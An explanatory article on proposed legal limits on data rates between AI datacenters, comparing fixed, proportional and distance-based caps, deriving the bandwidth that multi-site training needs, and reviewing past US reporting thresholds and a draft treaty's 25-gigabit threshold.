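# Fixed or proportional limits on network links between AI datacenters

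## What a link cap limits and the forms it can take

A link cap is a legal maximum on the rate at which data may pass between AI computing facilities. It appears in proposals to limit the training of very large AI models. Many of these proposals restrict computing power, because training at that scale takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. One version, a per-site compute cap, limits the computing power at any single facility. A developer who reaches that limit can build more facilities and connect them with optical fiber so that they train one model together. The compute cap's effect then depends largely on how much data the fiber may carry.

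As of early October 2026, no government appears to have adopted a cap on links between AI sites. The idea exists in a few proposals and small prototypes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a related limit on four GPUs and call the result an initial proof of concept. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* is a company brief describing a design the company has not yet built. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead, but conceded that the political will for it does not exist. The closest measure in use has a different purpose. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, limits outgoing traffic as one of its defenses against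 model theft.

### How several sites train one model

A site is an AI computing facility that a rule counts as a single unit. Its chips are accelerators, which are built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Chips differ in speed, so it helps to express computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Each H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second.

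A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in steps. In each step, the accelerators run a batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model, measure how badly it predicted the text, and calculate the small change to each parameter that would have improved the prediction. Together these changes are called the gradient, which has one entry per parameter and is therefore about as large as the model itself. The accelerators then adjust the parameters slightly. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run across the eastern United States with about 1.8 million steps, each taking just under five seconds.

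The simplest way to spread a training step over several sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a copy of the model and computes a gradient from a different share of the batch. The sites then synchronize by exchanging their gradients, averaging them and applying the average to every copy, so that the copies still match. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, describe the usual arrangement as lock-step, meaning that no chip starts the next step until all of them have finished. A single chip that runs 10% slow therefore slows the whole run to its pace. The sites can differ in size. If one campus has 100,000 GPUs and another has 75,000, the smaller one processes about three quarters as much data per step, and its gradient gets less weight in the average.

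Each synchronization sends data the size of the whole model over the link, and ordinary training synchronizes at every step. Developers can greatly reduce this load by synchronizing less often or compressing what they send. They can also divide the model among sites instead of the data. In pipeline parallelism, each site holds some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the next site.

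### Why a cap on sites leads to links between them

Developers already link sites, without any legal cap, because electricity is scarce. Epoch AI looked for US gas plants with spare capacity and found none with more than about 800 megawatts, so its hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run uses 23 plants, joined by 4,800 km of fiber. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the company has built two datacenters connected by dedicated fiber to work together on a single training job, and it placed them far apart because of where land and power were available. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* gives the distance as roughly 700 miles. Microsoft added over 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in one year, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025).

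Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one large campus where possible, since every long link adds engineering work and another point of failure. A per-site compute cap would legally rule out that option, and a weak grid can have the same effect. If the cap were 100,000 H100-equivalents, a developer who wanted a million would need ten sites with good links between them. The price of the links would hardly deter anyone, because Epoch AI estimates the cost of the network in its analysis at $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the datacenters.

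A rule could avoid the problem by limiting the training run instead of the site. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would prohibit any run above 10^24 total operations, wherever the chips are. But enforcing that rule requires establishing what the chips were doing, whereas an inspector can check a limit on a site by counting its chips. Limits on links have some of the same practical appeal. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that two compute governance researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, think developers would struggle to hide a decentralized training project, partly because laying the fiber takes large and visible construction work. This argument applies to links of the size that large-scale training uses today, and would be weaker if training came to need only modest ones.

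### What the cap counts

A link cap applies to usable bits per second, averaged over a stated interval. Both halves of that definition matter.

"Usable" refers to the data rate two sites can exchange with the equipment now in place, which may be less than the cable between them could carry. Patel and colleagues explain that digging the trench makes up most of the cost of a land route, so companies lay hundreds or thousands of fiber pairs at once and leave many unused. A pair in service typically carries 20 to 60 terabits per second, depending on the equipment at its ends. A regulator who counted cables would therefore get a poor estimate of what two sites can exchange today, but a fair estimate of what they could exchange after an upgrade.

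The period over which a cap averages traffic matters because training traffic comes in bursts. In Epoch AI's plan, neighboring sites are connected by a link of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second in each direction. The model has 72 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, so each synchronization transfers 1.15 petabits. This takes about a fifth of a second, and the link can then be idle until the next step. Averaged over a minute, the traffic is about 0.24 petabits per second. A cap of 1 petabit per second would therefore not affect this run if it applied to the one-minute average, but it would stretch each transfer to more than a second if it applied to the momentary rate.

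An averaged cap works as a data allowance equal to the rate multiplied by the interval. A longer interval lets an operator save up more of the allowance and use it in one burst, though the total allowed over time stays the same. This suits training methods that synchronize rarely. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin had two machines synchronize every 500 steps, the link stayed quiet for long stretches and then spiked to between 0.15 and 0.20 gigabytes per second (1.2 to 1.6 gigabits per second). They average traffic over five minutes. Because their monitor takes a reading only every 15 seconds and could miss a short burst, they add an alarm for any hour in which more than 2 gigabytes pass. Lucid Computing recommends averaging over 60 seconds.

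### Four forms

W is the largest permitted data rate, C is the computing power at the sites, and d is the distance between them. The values in the table are invented to illustrate the forms of cap for two sites 500 km apart.

| Form | Formula | Example | Two sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each | Two sites of 100,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | W = constant | 100 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s |
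| Proportional | W = r × C | r = 1 Mb/s per H100-equivalent at one site | 10 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s |
| Distance-dependent | W = f(d) | 100 Gb/s up to 100 km, 10 Gb/s beyond | 10 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s |
| Mixed | W = W₀ + r × C, with or without a ceiling | W₀ = 10 Gb/s, r as above, ceiling 50 Gb/s | 20 Gb/s | 50 Gb/s |

Under the fixed limit, the larger pair gets a tenth as much data rate per chip as the smaller pair. Under the proportional limit, the allowance per chip is the same at every site, and C can be measured in accelerators or megawatts. The mixed form gives every link a floor, W₀, so that a small site can still do ordinary business, then adds an amount proportional to C, up to a ceiling. Without the ceiling, the larger pair in the table would get 110 Gb/s.

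A distance-dependent cap can measure distance in kilometers or in milliseconds of delay, since light in fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, or 5 milliseconds each way over 1,000 km. This form is appealing because developers themselves treat nearby and distant sites differently. Patel and colleagues expected sites less than 100 km apart to synchronize more often than sites in different regions. They assumed that companies could reach about 5 petabits per second within a region and 1 petabit per second between regions. The formula does not specify whether the cap, W, should fall or rise with distance, d.

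Fixed and proportional limits differ only when the linked racks or sites vary in size. Lucid Computing recommends 1 Gb/s for each rack of 72 GPUs, or about 14 Mb/s per GPU. If all racks are identical, the per-rack and per-GPU limits are the same rule. Sites are seldom identical (those in Epoch AI's plan range from 300 to 800 megawatts), so anyone writing a rule for sites has to choose between a fixed limit and one proportional to size.

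### Two tests for the number

A cap of any form must be lower than the bandwidth prohibited training needs and higher than the bandwidth permitted work needs. Permitted work is mainly inference, which means running finished models for users. A cap might meet both conditions because inference moves tokens in and out, and these are tiny compared with the gradients that training moves.

A link that is too slow for training does not stop it, though. It makes the run take longer. The first test therefore needs a target slowdown, s. If training at full speed requires a bandwidth B and permitted work requires N, the cap must satisfy

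N ≤ W ≤ B / s.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give an example using pods, which are groups of accelerators with fast links inside and slow links to the outside. In the example, pods of 128 H100s train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. Each pod must send and receive a gradient of about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. Text inference on the same pod needs at most 85 kilobytes per second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth, so almost any cap between the two rates would restrict training while allowing inference.

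The gap between the bandwidth needed for training and for inference narrows if, as Scher and Thiergart then suppose, a violator synchronizes a hundred times less often and compresses each exchange a hundredfold. B, the bandwidth needed to train at full speed, falls to 13.1 megabytes per second, about 150 times what inference needs. To slow training by a factor of about 100 while still allowing inference, the cap must be between 85 and 131 kilobytes per second. They suggest 125 (1 Mb/s) as an illustration, and they expect that compressing the tokens would lower the minimum. Even so, if a violator cut training traffic by another factor of ten, no cap would meet both requirements unless the regulator accepted a smaller slowdown.

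The lowest workable cap also depends on which uses the law permits. In the small experiment by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, training traffic averaged about 1 gigabyte per second and text inference about 10 kilobytes per second, but image generation reached 700 kilobytes per second, not far below their proposed hard limit of 1 megabyte per second. Lucid Computing estimates that image-heavy work could bring 30 to 60 megabytes per second into a rack of 72 newer GPUs. Loading a model is also difficult under a low cap. At 1 Mb/s the Llama model would take about 75 days to arrive, so Scher and Thiergart propose a physical switch that opens the fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Operators could also use any such exception to send gradients.

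### Between what and what

Published bandwidth figures refer to links at very different levels, and some of them are not caps. The last column below divides each figure by the number of accelerators at one end of the link.

| Link between | Published figure | What the figure is | Per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines in one building | 400 Gb/s per port | Installed capacity, Epoch AI | 400 Gb/s |
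| Nodes (servers), two GPUs each in the test | 1–10 Mb/s | Proposed cap, Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 0.5–5 Mb/s |
| Pods of 128 H100s | 1 Mb/s each way | Illustrative cap, Scher and Thiergart | 0.008 Mb/s |
| Pods of 72 GB200s | 1 Gb/s each way | Recommended cap, Lucid Computing | 14 Mb/s |
| Sites of 300 MW and more | 6 Pb/s each way | Need of an imaginary run, Epoch AI | 54 Gb/s at the smallest site |

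The two pod caps differ by a factor of nearly 1,800 per chip. Part of the gap comes from the faster chip and part from Lucid Computing's allowance for images. Lucid's design also relies less on the cap, because it would route requests to pods at random, which makes it hard for one pod to reach another.

Converting a pod limit into a site limit takes more than dividing by the number of chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a pod design in which chips communicate freely inside a fixed group and hardly at all beyond it. This design restricts traffic even between pods in the same building. A cap on links between sites leaves traffic within each site unrestricted, so all the pods at a site can average their gradients over fast local connections and send out a single copy of the result.

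A site of 100,000 H100s can be divided into 781 pods of 128. If each pod is allowed 1 Mb/s and the site cap is the sum of the pod caps, the site is allowed 781 Mb/s. The compressed training run in Scher and Thiergart's example needs 13.1 megabytes per second, or 105 Mb/s. A whole site needs no more than one pod did if each pod still does the same work per step, though smaller batches would shorten the steps and raise the need. On these figures, the site cap would be more than seven times what the run needs, although the pod caps were meant to slow that run a hundredfold.

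## How much bandwidth training across sites needs

Whether a link cap should be fixed or proportional depends partly on what determines the bandwidth that training needs. With data parallelism, the need depends on the training run as a whole and hardly at all on the two sites that a link connects, because it is set by how much data crosses the link when the sites synchronize and how much time passes between synchronizations. A proportional limit would match the need if it grew with the size of each site.

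### The data in one exchange

When M sites train a model together, each site has a gradient of N numbers and needs the average of all M gradients. Epoch AI assumes that the sites use a two-way ring, in which each site has links to two neighbors. Each site cuts its gradient into M pieces. For each piece, two neighboring sites send their values around the ring in opposite directions, and each site along the way adds its own values before passing the sum on. The two partial sums meet at a site on the far side of the ring, which then sends the total back both ways. Each piece has a different meeting point, which keeps all the links equally busy.

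By the end, every link has carried (M − 1)/M of a gradient in each direction. For 23 sites that is 96%, close enough to treat as a whole gradient of N × b bits, where b is the number of bits per parameter (usually 16). If the sites compress their gradients by a factor of k before sending them, each link carries about N × b / k bits in each direction.

No other route would move much less data in total. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates that each participant must receive almost two gradients' worth of data to get an exact sum. A site on the ring receives this minimum, almost one gradient's worth from each neighbor. Network switches that do the adding could roughly halve the minimum. But the sites can spread the same total over more links. If each of the 23 sites had a direct link to every other, each link would carry only about 9%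 of a gradient each way. A separate cap on each link is therefore weaker than a cap on all data entering and leaving a site.

### The time between exchanges

Training takes about six operations per token for every parameter the model uses, two to run the model and four to compute the gradient. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any given token. Call the number of these active parameters Nₐ. If B is the global batch, meaning all the tokens that all the sites process in one step, then a step takes 6 × Nₐ × B operations. (From here on, B and N stand for the batch and the parameter count, no longer for bandwidths.) If the whole run performs C operations per second, the step lasts

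t = 6 × Nₐ × B / C seconds.

C is the rate the chips actually achieve, which is well below their rated speed. Epoch AI assumes 30%.

Sites that synchronize every H steps have H × t seconds for each exchange, provided they can communicate and compute at the same time. Dividing the data by the time gives the required bandwidth on each link, in each direction:

W_req = b × (N / Nₐ) × C / (6 × H × k × B).

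The formula has no term that describes an individual site. If a developer splits the same run over 230 sites instead of 23, each link needs practically the same bandwidth, but each site has a tenth as many accelerators, so the requirement per accelerator is ten times as high. If the developer adds sites to speed up the run, C goes up, and the requirement rises on every link in the ring, including links between sites that have not changed, unless a larger batch offsets the increase.

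The bandwidth needed does not depend on the size of a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. N equals Nₐ in such a model, so the two cancel. Doubling the model doubles both the data in each exchange and the time each step takes. A mixture of experts needs more bandwidth relative to its computation, because the sites must exchange gradients for all the parameters while computing with only a fraction of them for each token.

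### A 10-gigawatt example

Epoch AI's hypothetical run uses 3.7 million GPUs at 23 sites. At 30% of their rated speed, they perform about 5.5 × 10^21 operations per second. The model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active, and the batch is 1.1 billion tokens. Each training step therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^12) × (1.1 × 10^9), or about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, and lasts 4.8 seconds. Exchanging 1.15 petabits evenly over that time requires about 240 terabits per second.

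This is 25 times lower than the 6 petabits per second in Epoch AI's plan. The plan assumes that the chips sit idle during each exchange, and it allows these pauses to lengthen the run by at most 5%. That leaves about a quarter of a second for each exchange, including the time signals take to travel through the fiber. Epoch AI calls the assumption of idle chips pessimistic, since a site can start sending the gradient for the model's last layer while it is still computing those for earlier layers.

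The average site in the plan has about 161,000 GPUs and draws 435 megawatts, which gives these figures for one link in one direction:

| Case | Per link | Per accelerator at one site | Per megawatt at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips wait during the exchange (the published plan) | 6 Pb/s | 37 Gb/s | 13.8 Tb/s |
| Full overlap, synchronizing every step | 240 Tb/s | 1.5 Gb/s | 550 Gb/s |
| Full overlap, synchronizing every 100 steps | 2.4 Tb/s | 15 Mb/s | 5.5 Gb/s |

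Bandwidth per megawatt varies widely around the averages because every link in the ring needs the same 240 terabits per second, whatever the size of the sites. That is 800 gigabits per second per megawatt at the smallest sites and 300 at the largest.

The published plan needs about 120 pairs of fibers between neighboring sites. With full overlap, it would need five. If the sites synchronized every 100 steps, the traffic would fit into three of the 64 channels on a single pair. That would be 15 megabits per second per accelerator, almost exactly what Lucid Computing's per-rack cap would allow if a regulator added it up over a whole site. Home internet would still be far too slow. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, from Epoch AI, gives 60 megabits per second as a typical upload speed, and sending this model's gradient once at that speed would take 222 days.

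Much of the requirement comes from the choice of a mixture of experts. A dense model trained with the same compute and batch size would need about 13 terabits per second, 18 times less. As a stress test, Epoch AI also assumed that all the compute goes to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Epoch AI expects a real project to use much of its compute for generating synthetic data and for reinforcement learning, both of which are easier to spread over distant sites.

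### How much the overlap matters

Full overlap is an ideal, because a site cannot send a gradient before computing it and spends the first third of each step running the model forward. Even if the site sent each layer's gradient as soon as it was ready, it would have at most 3.2 of the 4.8 seconds for sending, and the bandwidth requirement would rise to about 360 terabits per second. To use the whole step, the site would have to start the next batch before the last exchange had finished, with slightly outdated parameters. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) mention a version of this technique in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, but caution that its effect on training at scale needs separate study.

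For a regulator the question turns out to matter less than it does for an engineer. Suppose a cap W is below the requirement. With full overlap, the run slows by a factor of W_req / W. Without any overlap, the exchange time comes on top of the computing time, and the factor is 1 + W_req / W. For the 10-gigawatt run, ignoring travel time in the fiber, the bandwidth that produces a given slowdown is:

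| Run takes | With full overlap | With no overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% longer | 229 Tb/s | 4,800 Tb/s |
| 2 times as long | 120 Tb/s | 240 Tb/s |
| 10 times as long | 24 Tb/s | 27 Tb/s |
| 100 times as long | 2.4 Tb/s | 2.4 Tb/s |

Overlapping communication with computation matters a great deal to an engineer who wants to run at nearly full speed, but it barely changes the cap needed to slow the run tenfold. The 6 petabits per second is a comfortable design choice for a developer who faces no cap. If a regulator took it as the requirement and set the cap at a tenth of it, 600 terabits per second, the cap would slow the run by at most 40%, and with good overlap it would not slow the run at all.

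### Checking the formula against simulations

Charles and colleagues simulated the bandwidth that three models would need at different levels of utilization, the share of time that chips spend computing. A run at 95% utilization goes at almost full speed. At 50% it takes twice as long as at full speed, which halves the bandwidth required under the formula. The table applies the formula to their step times, assuming 16 bits per parameter and full overlap.

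| Model | Step | Formula, full speed | Simulated, 95% | Formula, half speed | Simulated, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10B dense model | 0.8 s | 200 Gb/s | 222 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s | 105 Gb/s |
| Llama 3, 405B | 26 s | 249 Gb/s | 324 Gb/s | 125 Gb/s | 127 Gb/s |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671B | 20 s | 537 Gb/s | 687 Gb/s | 268 Gb/s | 324 Gb/s |

The formula's estimates are all slightly below the simulated values, but within about 30% of them. The simulated values are spaced about 20% apart, so a much closer match would be luck. The simulation evidently overlaps most of the exchange with computation, because the bandwidth it requires only about doubles between 50% and 95% utilization. If the chips had to wait for the exchange, the required bandwidth would increase 19-fold.

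Scher and Thiergart put the requirement for a Llama model of the same size as the one in the Llama row at 131 gigabytes per second, or about 1,050 gigabits. Their figure is higher only because they use a step of 6.2 seconds, while the Llama row uses 26. The model and the number of bits are the same.

The formula matches the simulation less well for runs that synchronize rarely. Charles and colleagues studied DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps before the sites average their changes. With H = 100, the formula predicts a hundredfold drop in required bandwidth. In the simulation, the requirement for Llama drops about 63-fold at 50% utilization, from 127 to 2 gigabits per second, but less than tenfold at 95%, from 324 to 34. This is probably because standard DiLoCo stops training to synchronize. A hundred steps take 2,600 seconds, so a run can wait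 only about 137 seconds if it is to reach 95% utilization. Sending the model in that time requires 47 gigabits per second, whereas spreading the transfer over all 2,600 seconds would require 2.5.

That lower figure seems attainable. In the simulations in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), the best version of the method reached 95% utilization with between 1 and 5 gigabits per second. The requirement stayed roughly constant from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, as the cancellation in the formula predicts for dense models. It can even fall as models grow if the step time grows faster than the model, for instance because the batch grows too, since longer steps leave more time for the exchange.

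The calculations above assume that the sites divide the data (data parallelism). They could instead divide the model's layers in a pipeline. The traffic would then depend on the model's width, which is the number of values it passes from one layer to the next for each token. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give Falcon-180B 180 billion parameters, a width of 12,288 and a batch of about 4 million tokens. A boundary between two pipeline stages would carry about 52 billion values each way per step, compared with 180 billion for data parallelism. In the 10-gigawatt example, a pipeline would need less bandwidth than data parallelism for any width below about 65,000. But a pipeline has to pass on every token at every step, so it cannot reduce traffic by synchronizing less often. If the sites synchronize only every 100 steps, data parallelism should need far less bandwidth than a pipeline.

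### How large the batch can be

A larger batch makes each step longer without increasing the amount of data exchanged, so a developer facing a cap would want B to be as large as possible. The critical batch size limits how far this helps. A gradient is an estimate based on a sample of text, and more tokens make it more precise. Beyond the critical batch size, the estimate is already precise enough that extra tokens in the same step improve training very little.

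Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use a formula for this cost. If D_min is the smallest number of tokens that can bring a model to a given quality, then training with batch B takes

D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit) tokens.

At the critical batch size, B_crit, a run uses twice the minimum number of tokens and takes twice the minimum number of steps. A larger batch can therefore at most halve the number of steps, so it can at most halve the slowdown from a bandwidth cap. Suppose a developer already at the critical batch size makes the batch nine times larger. The required bandwidth falls ninefold, but the run needs five times as many tokens and therefore five times as much computation. A cap that would have slowed the run by a factor of nine now slows it by a factor of five.

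B_crit is therefore the number that matters. To measure it, Bergsma and colleagues trained small language models at many batch sizes and on different amounts of data, then fitted curves to estimate how many tokens each batch size needed to reach the same quality. They found that B_crit rises with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens and does not depend on model size. Their exponent was about 0.46 when they fitted only the smaller runs and about 0.5 when they included the larger ones. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues had found 0.47 with a different dataset, architecture and training schedule. This agreement is fairly good evidence for the exponent, at least at the scales both teams tested.

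Frontier training runs are far larger than those scales. One of the larger runs in *Power Lines* trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI gets its batch of 1.1 billion tokens by extending the trend to 2,000 trillion tokens, 20,000 times as many. Over that range, an exponent of 0.46 instead of 0.5 would make the batch about a third smaller. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a batch of about 360 million tokens for the same run, partly because they define the critical point more strictly, as the batch size at which training requires 20% more tokens. The required bandwidth would then be about 740 terabits per second instead of 240. The largest batch that Epoch AI cites from an actual run, DeepSeek-V3's, was 63 million tokens. At that size, the hypothetical run would need 4.2 petabits per second even with full overlap.

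Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, writing before *Power Lines*, were much more cautious about batch size, using 4 million tokens in their closed-form estimate. With that batch, the 10-gigawatt run would need 66 petabits per second, and its steps would last about 17 milliseconds, too short for a signal to get around the ring. They were studying the limit on training with ordinary datacenter networks, which they put at about 2 × 10^28 operations for a three-month run of a dense model on H100s. Beyond that, the chips spend too much time waiting for data. When they let the batch grow as fast as the developer DeepSeek had reported, the limit rose to 3 × 10^33. Changing the assumption about batches shifts the limit by five orders of magnitude, which is a good reason to treat any single figure for required bandwidth as provisional.

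### How the requirement grows with compute

The trend in batch sizes also determines how fast a cap would go out of date. The result below is derived from published trends, and no one appears to have measured it directly.

Suppose the length of a run stays fixed, so that a run with ten times the total compute needs ten times the operations per second. Developers commonly divide extra compute about equally between a larger model and more data, in which case the data grows as C^0.5. If the batch stays at its critical size and that size grows with the square root of the data, the batch grows as C^0.25. The required bandwidth is proportional to C / B, so it grows as

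C / C^0.25 = C^0.75.

Tenfold more compute then requires about 5.6 times the bandwidth. The derivation also assumes that the ratio of total to active parameters, the number of bits, the compression and the number of steps between exchanges all stay the same. Compression and the number of steps between exchanges are choices of method, and developers are working to improve both.

Other views of the batch give other exponents, though the range is not very wide:

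| Assumption about the batch | Batch grows as | Requirement grows as | Tenfold compute needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays fixed | constant | C | 10 times |
| Theoretical baseline of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | C^0.17 | C^0.83 | 6.8 times |
| Square root of data, Bergsma and colleagues | C^0.25 | C^0.75 | 5.6 times |
| DeepSeek's reported trend | C^0.33 | C^0.67 | 4.7 times |

Charles and colleagues studied the batch size that gives the best model for a fixed amount of data, which is smaller than the critical batch size. Their fits imply that the bandwidth requirement grows as about C^0.86 for ordinary data parallelism and C^0.76 for DiLoCo with two copies of the model. DiLoCo also tolerates larger batches. At 10 billion parameters, the fits put its best batch size at about three times that of ordinary data parallelism, so DiLoCo reduces the requirement by more than the factor H alone.

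How developers use extra compute affects the bandwidth requirement more than these differences between studies do. If they put all of it into data and keep the model the same size, the batch size and the requirement both grow as C^0.5. If they put all of it into a larger model, the critical batch size stays the same and the requirement grows in proportion to C. Spreading the same training over 200 days instead of 100 halves both C and the required bandwidth.

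As a training run grows, the bandwidth it needs per accelerator can rise or fall, depending on where the developer puts the new chips. If the 10-gigawatt run were ten times larger, the C^0.75 rule would raise the requirement for each link from 240 terabits per second to about 1.35 petabits. If the developer expands the same 23 sites, the requirement per accelerator falls from 1.5 gigabits per second to about 0.84. Under a per-site compute cap the existing sites cannot expand, so the developer needs 230 sites of the old size, and the requirement per accelerator rises to about 8.4 gigabits per second.

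## The fixed limit

A fixed limit of 1 terabit per second allows the same data rate between two campuses of 500,000 accelerators as between two buildings of 5,000.

With full overlap, the slowdown is the required bandwidth divided by the cap. Under a cap of 1 terabit per second, the 10-gigawatt run would take 240 times as long if its sites synchronized at every step, so a run planned for 100 days would last about 66 years. If they synchronized every 100 steps, the run would take 2.4 times as long, or 240 days. With no overlap, the slowdowns would be 241 and 3.4 times.

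| Fixed limit per link | Synchronizing every step | Every 100 steps | Every 100 steps, with tenfold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Tb/s | 2.4 times as long | no effect | no effect |
| 10 Tb/s | 24 times | no effect | no effect |
| 1 Tb/s | 240 times | 2.4 times | no effect |
| 100 Gb/s | 2,400 times | 24 times | 2.4 times |

The table counts only the time spent waiting for data. Rare synchronization and heavy compression can also make training less effective per token, which would add to the delay.

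The largest slowdown factors in the table would never occur in practice, because a developer can always train at a single site instead. The biggest site in the example draws 800 megawatts, 8% of the total, so it would take 12.5 times the planned period, or about three and a half years, to finish the run alone. Once a cap slows the joint run by more than that, the developer does better to use only the biggest site. For training that synchronizes at every step, this happens at about 19 terabits per second, and lowering the cap further has no additional effect. If the sites synchronize every 100 steps, the threshold falls to about 190 gigabits per second. A regulator who expects developers to use that method therefore gains nothing by lowering the cap from 190 gigabits per second to 50.

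### The case for a single number

The best technical argument for a fixed limit comes from the bandwidth formula, in which the requirement depends on the run and hardly at all on the individual sites. Solving the formula for computing power gives the most that a run can use before the links hold it back:

C_max = 6 × H × k × B × W × Nₐ / (b × N).

Here W is the cap, and the other symbols mean the same as before. At 1 terabit per second, with synchronization every 100 steps, the 10-gigawatt run can use about 2.3 × 10^21 operations per second, the output of ten of its 23 sites. The other 13 would add no speed unless the developer found a way to use a larger batch. For a given training method, a fixed limit therefore sets a maximum speed for the whole run. Building bigger sites does not raise that maximum, because the allowance does not grow with the site.

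The ceiling depends on the kind of model. A dense model trained with the same compute and batch size would need only about 130 gigabits per second if it synchronized every 100 steps, so a cap of 1 terabit per second would not slow it.

A fixed limit is also simpler to verify, because an inspector can measure the traffic on a fiber, or check that the equipment at its ends cannot exceed the permitted rate, without knowing how many chips the site has. This advantage is smaller if a per-site compute cap is also in force, because someone then has to count the chips anyway. But a compute cap only requires an inspector to establish that a site is below the maximum, while a proportional limit would require an actual figure for every site's computing power, and a new one each time the operator replaced its chips.

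The rule has to specify whether the limit applies to each link or to a site's total traffic. If it allows 1 terabit per second on each link, the 23 sites can get around it by linking every site directly to every other. Each link then needs only about 210 gigabits per second when the sites synchronize every 100 steps. A limit on all the traffic entering and leaving a site prevents this.

That version has its own problem because the total may include traffic to ordinary users. Scaling Lucid Computing's estimate for image-heavy work from a rack to a site gives 33 to 67 gigabits per second for 10,000 GPUs and 330 to 670 for 100,000. A cap of 100 gigabits per second would be enough for the smaller site but far too low for the larger one. A cap of 1 terabit per second would accommodate both, but the smaller site would have at least 15 times the bandwidth its lawful work requires and could use the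 surplus to send gradients. The regulator could exempt traffic to users, but inspectors would then have to distinguish it from traffic to other AI sites, and the rule would lose the simplicity of measuring one total.

### The reporting thresholds of 2023 and 2024

Governments and researchers have already written fixed bandwidth numbers into AI rules, so there is some record of how well such numbers work. The numbers described below determine which chips or groups of chips a rule covers, but none of them caps the links between sites. An operator above the threshold has to report, register or obtain a license, and may otherwise use links of any speed.

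President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to tell the US government about large computing clusters. The rule covered machines that were in a single datacenter, were "transitively" connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and were together capable of 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. "Transitively" means that if machine A connects to B and B connects to C, all three belong to the same cluster even without a direct link between A and C.

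The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, and its numbers, including the 100-gigabit figure, applied only until then. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that kept the 10^20 figure but raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) pointed out the increase to its clients. The bureau gave no reason for it, writing only that it expected to update the conditions as technology advanced. This is a guess, but the bureau may have been keeping up with datacenter networks, which had been getting faster, with 400 gigabits per port now common in AI clusters.

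The proposal also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single datacenter, which could have mattered more than the new number. Under the order, two halves of a cluster in different buildings counted as two clusters, and neither was reportable if each fell below 10^20. The proposal might have counted them as one, depending on the meaning of "data center networking". The proposed rule did not define the phrase, which could include long-distance fiber between campuses or only the cables inside a building. The bureau also did not specify whether the 300 gigabits referred to one port or to all of a machine's ports combined.

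Even on the broad reading, a training method that communicates little could have stayed below the bandwidth threshold. If the 10-gigawatt run synchronized every 100 steps and compressed its updates tenfold, it would need 240 gigabits per second on each link. A developer could divide the chips among some 200 sites, each below 10^20 operations per second, and none of them would have counted as a large cluster. The developer would still have had to report the run, because the same proposal separately covered any training run of more than 10^26 operations, regardless of bandwidth.

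Neither text lasted long enough to become obsolete. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the order that the proposed rule relied on (White House, 2025). The AGORA database of AI legislation lists the rule as not finalized (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), and no final version appears to have followed.

One of the public comments shows how a numerical limit can stay in use after the reasons for it no longer apply. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) asked the bureau, on behalf of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, to create a registry of large groups of advanced chips. He used the order's definition of a large group, including its 100-gigabit figure and its reference to a single datacenter. That registry would have left out a cluster spread over several small sites, which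 the bureau's wording might have covered.

### A 25-gigabit threshold in a draft treaty

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses a much lower number for a stricter purpose. It would require governments to move every "covered chip cluster" into a declared and monitored facility. A covered cluster is any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power that are in the same place, have more than 25 gigabits per second of total bandwidth between separate machines, or are networked to work together.

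The third condition covers chips that train a model together at any bandwidth, but to apply it an inspector has to establish what the machines were doing. The second condition is still useful because, above 25 gigabits per second, the inspector only has to establish what connects them.

Scher and colleagues wanted the limit to be high enough that ordinary people would not break the rules by accident, and 25 gigabits per second is faster than internet connections outside datacenters. They also wanted it low enough to make training across many unregistered clusters difficult. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds that developers typically rely on much faster connections and considered consumer internet too slow for training.

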